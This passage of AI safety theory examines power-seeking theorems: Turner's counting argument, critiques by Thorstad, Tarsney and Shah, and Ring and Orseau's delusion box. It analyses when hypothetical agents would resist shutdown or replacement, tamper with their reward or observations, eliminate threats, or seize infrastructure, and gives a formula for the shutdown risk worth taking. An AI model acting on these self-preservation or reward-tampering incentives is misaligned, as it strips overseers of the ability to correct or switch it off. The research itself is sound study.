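$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

where $V^*_R(s)$ is the value of the best policy under reward function $R$. Suppose every state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave then has a power of 1/2, the average reward of a single state. A state from which the agent can move to any of three permanent states has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three.

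Turner later found that the argument requires only a finite set of outcomes and an agent that maximises expected utility over them. It doesn't require a Markov decision process or an agent that sees everything, so it also applies to agents that value their observations.

In Turner's example, an agent watches a black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips pixel 1 on its first move, nothing it does afterwards changes the image. With two pixels and three steps, flipping pixel 1 first leaves one possible observation history, while flipping pixel 2 first leaves four, because the agent has two choices at each of the remaining two steps.

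Suppose the agent assigns a different utility to each of these five histories. There are 120 ways to shuffle the utilities among them. The history without control gets the highest utility in 24 of these, and one of the other four gets it in 96. So four fifths of the shuffled versions favour flipping pixel 2, whatever the five utilities are. If some utilities are equal, at least four fifths still rate flipping pixel 2 no lower than flipping pixel 1. In general, if the first action leaves one history open and the second leaves $N$, at least $N/(N+1)$ of the shuffled versions rate the second action no lower than the first. Turner's version has 10,000 pixels and 50 steps, so $N$ is $10^{196}$.

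An agent can have an incentive to keep control even if losing it wouldn't be unpleasant. Keeping control leaves it a larger set of possible histories, which is more likely to contain the best one. A chess program that scores positions at random shows the same effect. The best of many random scores tends to be high, so the program tends to move towards positions where it has many legal moves, and it beats copies of itself that look fewer moves ahead.

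### Goals about states, observations and actions

The same two-pixel agent gives very different counts under other kinds of goal.

| What utility depends on | Outcomes after flipping pixel 1 | Outcomes after flipping pixel 2 | Share of shuffles favouring pixel 2 | Share with 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The final state | 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| The observation history | 1 | 4 | 4/5 | all but about 1 in $10^{15}$ |
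| The actions and observations | 4 | 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The first row assumes that the agent stays in its final state forever and cares about average reward, so only that state matters. The state also includes whether the agent still has control. A longer episode adds many observation histories but no final states. By this count, an agent with a random goal about its observations has a much stronger incentive to keep control than one with a random goal about the final state.

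The tendency disappears in the last row, because a utility function over action-observation histories can reward the commands an agent sends after losing control, even though they do nothing. For example, such a function might give 1 to "pixel 1, pixel 2, pixel 2" and 0 to every other history. Each first move leads to four possible histories, so equally many shuffles of these values favour each move. Turner says the best behaviour for a random goal of this kind looks like random twitching.

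This result depends on the agent continuing to act. If flipping pixel 1 switched the agent off completely, only one action-observation history would follow, and the share favouring pixel 2 would return to four fifths. Goals about actions therefore remove the general incentive to keep influence over the world, but not necessarily the incentive to stay switched on.

For a robot that values water, the history value function $V(h)$ does not belong in the last row, even though it takes past actions as input. The robot uses past pumping only as evidence of how full the tank is. Two histories that leave the tank equally full at every step are worth the same to it, however often it pumped. The count therefore has to range over what the agent values, not everything it uses to estimate value.

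### What counts as a different outcome?

A critic of Turner's analysis pointed out that the tendency to keep control disappears if we add a log of the agent's actions to the state of the world. Every sequence of actions then leads to a different state, as in the last row of the table, and most utility functions over these enlarged states no longer favour keeping control. But the log changes neither the agent nor the rest of its surroundings, so adding it shouldn't make a dangerous agent safe.

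Turner accepted that the tendency vanishes for most goals over the enlarged states, but replied that the goals people would give an agent ignore the log. The log is also unlike anything real, because it has to keep recording the agent's choices even after something destroys the agent, when a security camera would record only the wreckage. The critic answered that the physical world might serve as such a log anyway, because if it is deterministic and reversible, its exact state at any later time reveals what happened before.

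Under partial observability, many actions can lead to the same observations, so an agent's observations may not reveal its past actions even in a reversible world. Goals about those observations can therefore still favour keeping control. Goals about coarse features of the world, such as whether a tank is full, can favour it for the same reason.

Rohin Shah argues that an agent can have consistent preferences without pursuing goals in the world. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent with consistent preferences between gambles acts as if it maximises expected utility. Some writers have inferred that any sufficiently intelligent agent will pursue goals in the world, but the theorem doesn't specify what the outcomes are. If they can be whole histories, even a robot that constantly twitches maximises some utility function. To get from consistency to goals, we have to assume that the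 agent cares about fairly coarse features of the world. Shah doesn't deny that advanced AI might care about such features, but he argues that the theorem doesn't show that it will.

### Do shuffled goals tell us about trained agents?

Thorstad's main objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on shuffled versions of them. Take an agent that values shutdown at 3 and seven other states at 2 or less. Seven eighths of the shuffles move the 3 to another state, but this agent will still shut itself down. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) gives an alternative reading of "most" as a claim about how easily the designers or the environment could have produced different values. That claim needs evidence about training, and the theorem contains none. Thorstad compares the agent to a person who can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder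 her. Most shuffles of that person's values favour a crime, but adding more possible crimes doesn't make the person more likely to commit one.

Tarsney uses a random utility function to represent ignorance of an agent's goals, and reaches a more favourable verdict. An agent with random utilities is more likely to choose one position over another if it offers all the same prospects plus others. Survival usually meets this condition, because a surviving agent can nearly always do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had been destroyed. But Tarsney doesn't argue that real agents will have anything like random goals.

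Even complete ignorance doesn't always yield a prediction. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

| Agent's utilities | Rule one outcome out | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
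| One outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the first position, and one that is hard to please prefers the second. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of random agents in every case.

Counting shuffles equally also ignores that training may favour simple goals. Suppose each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its probability. In the two-pixel example, every goal that favours losing control has four swapped versions that favour keeping it. Specifying one of the four takes two more bits, so each is a quarter as likely as the original, and all four together are only about as likely as it is. Describing the swap itself takes more bits, which lowers their probability further. Goals that favour keeping control might still be more common among simple goals, but the counting argument no longer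 proves it.

Turner now regards the pixel result as correct but practically irrelevant to alignment. Real policies aren't optimal, and a trained policy need not pursue reward. Turner and Tadepalli later dropped the assumption of optimality and found the same majorities for agents that settle for any good enough option, or that only tend to choose better ones, as long as changing a parameter can redirect the agents towards different outcomes. *The Veto Variable* cites this as part of its evidence that power-seeking is proven or measured wherever proof and measurement are possible. As Thorstad points out, it is still a conjecture that trained networks behave like these decision rules.

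The experiments on goal misgeneralisation suggest that trained agents' goals are neither random nor reliably good. In CoinRun, the agent learned to run to the end of the level, which was not what the designers wanted. But this goal fitted the training data closely, and randomly shuffling the reward would very rarely have produced it. To predict which subgoals trained agents share, we would need to know which goals fit their training, and the training values alone may not determine that.

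### From keeping options open to taking control

Thorstad also separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that some subgoals would help with many different goals, that many agents would pursue those subgoals, and that they would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but that doesn't mean Thorstad would rob a bank to get it. Turner and colleagues' theorem is about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. They conjectured that patient agents would also gather resources at other agents' expense, but Thorstad finds no extended argument for this in their paper.

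In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down forever. In a thought experiment, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Designers could then make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. Someone might object that a sophisticated agent would see the states in Dreamland as much the same and value them alike. But that objection also applies to the original argument for avoiding shutdown, because both arguments assume that values can be shuffled freely among states.

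The objection works against a count that treats every difference between states as something an agent might value. It is weaker when we know that the agent cares about its observations. Whether Dreamland appeals to such an agent depends on what the agent would observe there.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011) introduced the delusion box, which Hibbard's agent chose not to use, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. An agent using the box chooses a program $d$ and receives $o = d(o_e)$ instead of the environment's output $o_e$. The tank robot's lever is a crude delusion box with one setting.

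For an agent that values only its observations, a perfect box is what Tarsney calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Suppose the box lets the two-pixel agent display any of the four possible images at each of its three steps. The agent could then produce 64 observation histories, but it can reach only five of them by flipping pixels. If we assign 64 different utilities to these histories at random, the probability that the best one requires the box is 59/64, or about 92%.

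Ring and Orseau considered four idealised agents, which would need unlimited computing power.

| Agent | What it gets utility from | Would it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A reward that arrives as part of its observation | Yes, to set the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observing a target pattern, once | Yes, to produce the pattern sooner |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
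| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out possible environments | Not consistently, since its own output teaches it little |

The agents don't know at first that the box exists. If the reward-seeking agent expects an average reward of $\bar r$ without the box, it will use the box by the time it thinks the box exists with probability

$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

For $\bar r = 0.5$ this is two thirds. The goal-seeking agent's utility halves with each step of delay, so if reaching its goal takes ten steps in the world and three with the box, a probability above 1 in 128 is enough.

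The knowledge-seeking agent also has a utility that depends only on its history, but it has a reason to leave the box alone. Hibbard objects that seeking knowledge is too specialised a goal to be a general remedy, since designers usually want an agent to do something other than learn.

### Would an agent in the box be harmless?

Ring and Orseau argue that an agent that has maximised its reward with the box still needs to survive. They place the agent's program inside the environment, which can alter it, and consider a special case in which the only other possible program is a "simpleton" that never produces any reward. The box supplies the maximum reward as long as the agent's own program is intact, so the best policy for the reward-seeking agent is the same as for an agent whose sole aim is to preserve its code.

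*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* models self-delusion with an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. The agent has no later rewards to protect, so self-preservation can't arise in this model. Agents in the tomato garden and the experiment with movable blocks did change their own readings, but they faced no threat of shutdown, so those experiments don't test for self-preservation either.

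How far an agent would go to protect itself depends on how much the future matters to it. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 per step in the box and faces a probability $p$ of permanent shutdown after each step. It could remove this threat for good, but the attempt might get it shut down at once. The attempt is worthwhile if that risk is below

$$\frac{\gamma p}{1 - \gamma + \gamma p}$$

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Chance of shutdown per step | Largest risk worth taking |
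|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 1 in a million | 0.01% |
| 0.999999 | 1 in a million | 50% |

A patient agent would take large risks to remove even a tiny threat, but an impatient agent, or one that is already safe, would risk very little. The incentive to stay safe is also limited if the agent can reach its goal only once. For example, Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has to stay safe only until it has observed its target pattern.

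An agent could protect itself without attacking anyone. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state, which it could reach by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeking agent would be poor at defending itself, because it has to replace its observations with something predictable and so can't detect threats. The reward-seeking agent is more dangerous than the prediction-seeking agent because it can overwrite its reward and leave the rest of its observations intact.

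Other papers describe agents with larger ambitions. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) gives an example of a self-rewarding AI that does best by surviving for a long time or running many fast copies of itself, but doesn't judge how likely this is. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) suggests that stable wireheading, meaning an agent's lasting control over its own reward, could plausibly require control of all existing infrastructure. As a remedy, it proposes an agent that judges each action by the worst case among the world models it takes seriously. If one of those models predicts that tampering with the reward would earn little, because it wouldn't satisfy the human operators, the agent has no reason to try it.

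Tarsney's analysis partly supports both sides. Most agents have an incentive to seek near-absolute power unless they already expect to do very well without it or seeking it would require large sacrifices. An agent with a working box already does well. Controlling its own observations also takes nothing from anyone else, so the agent comes into conflict with people only if they want to switch it off or need its hardware.

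### What each kind of value predicts

An agent that values the state of the world may also protect itself, but it can care less about whether it does the work itself. Suppose an operator wants to replace the tank robot with a newer model that keeps the tank full more often. If the robot values a full tank and believes the operator, it should allow the replacement. A robot that values its own "full" readings gets none after it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist. A robot that values the gauge displaying "full", regardless of who reads it, could jam the gauge and then accept being switched off.

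| What the robot values | Would it jam the gauge? | Would it resist being replaced by a better robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Water in the tank | No | No |
| A gauge that reads "full" | Yes | Only if the jam wouldn't last without it |
| Its own "full" readings | Yes | Yes, if it cares about future readings |
| Its own pumping | No | Yes, if it cares about future pumping |

The table assumes that each robot understands its options and plans ahead. If training produces values over latent features, agents will commonly have staying operational as a subgoal only where they expect the world to go worse without them. A misaligned agent would often expect this when people want to replace it with one that has different goals. If training produces values over the agent's own future observations, nearly all such values make survival a subgoal, while the agent's interest in outside resources depends on what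 it needs to keep receiving those observations. A robot controlled by a kludge of learned habits may have no goal from which to derive subgoals. It would resist replacement only if one of its habits happened to have that effect.
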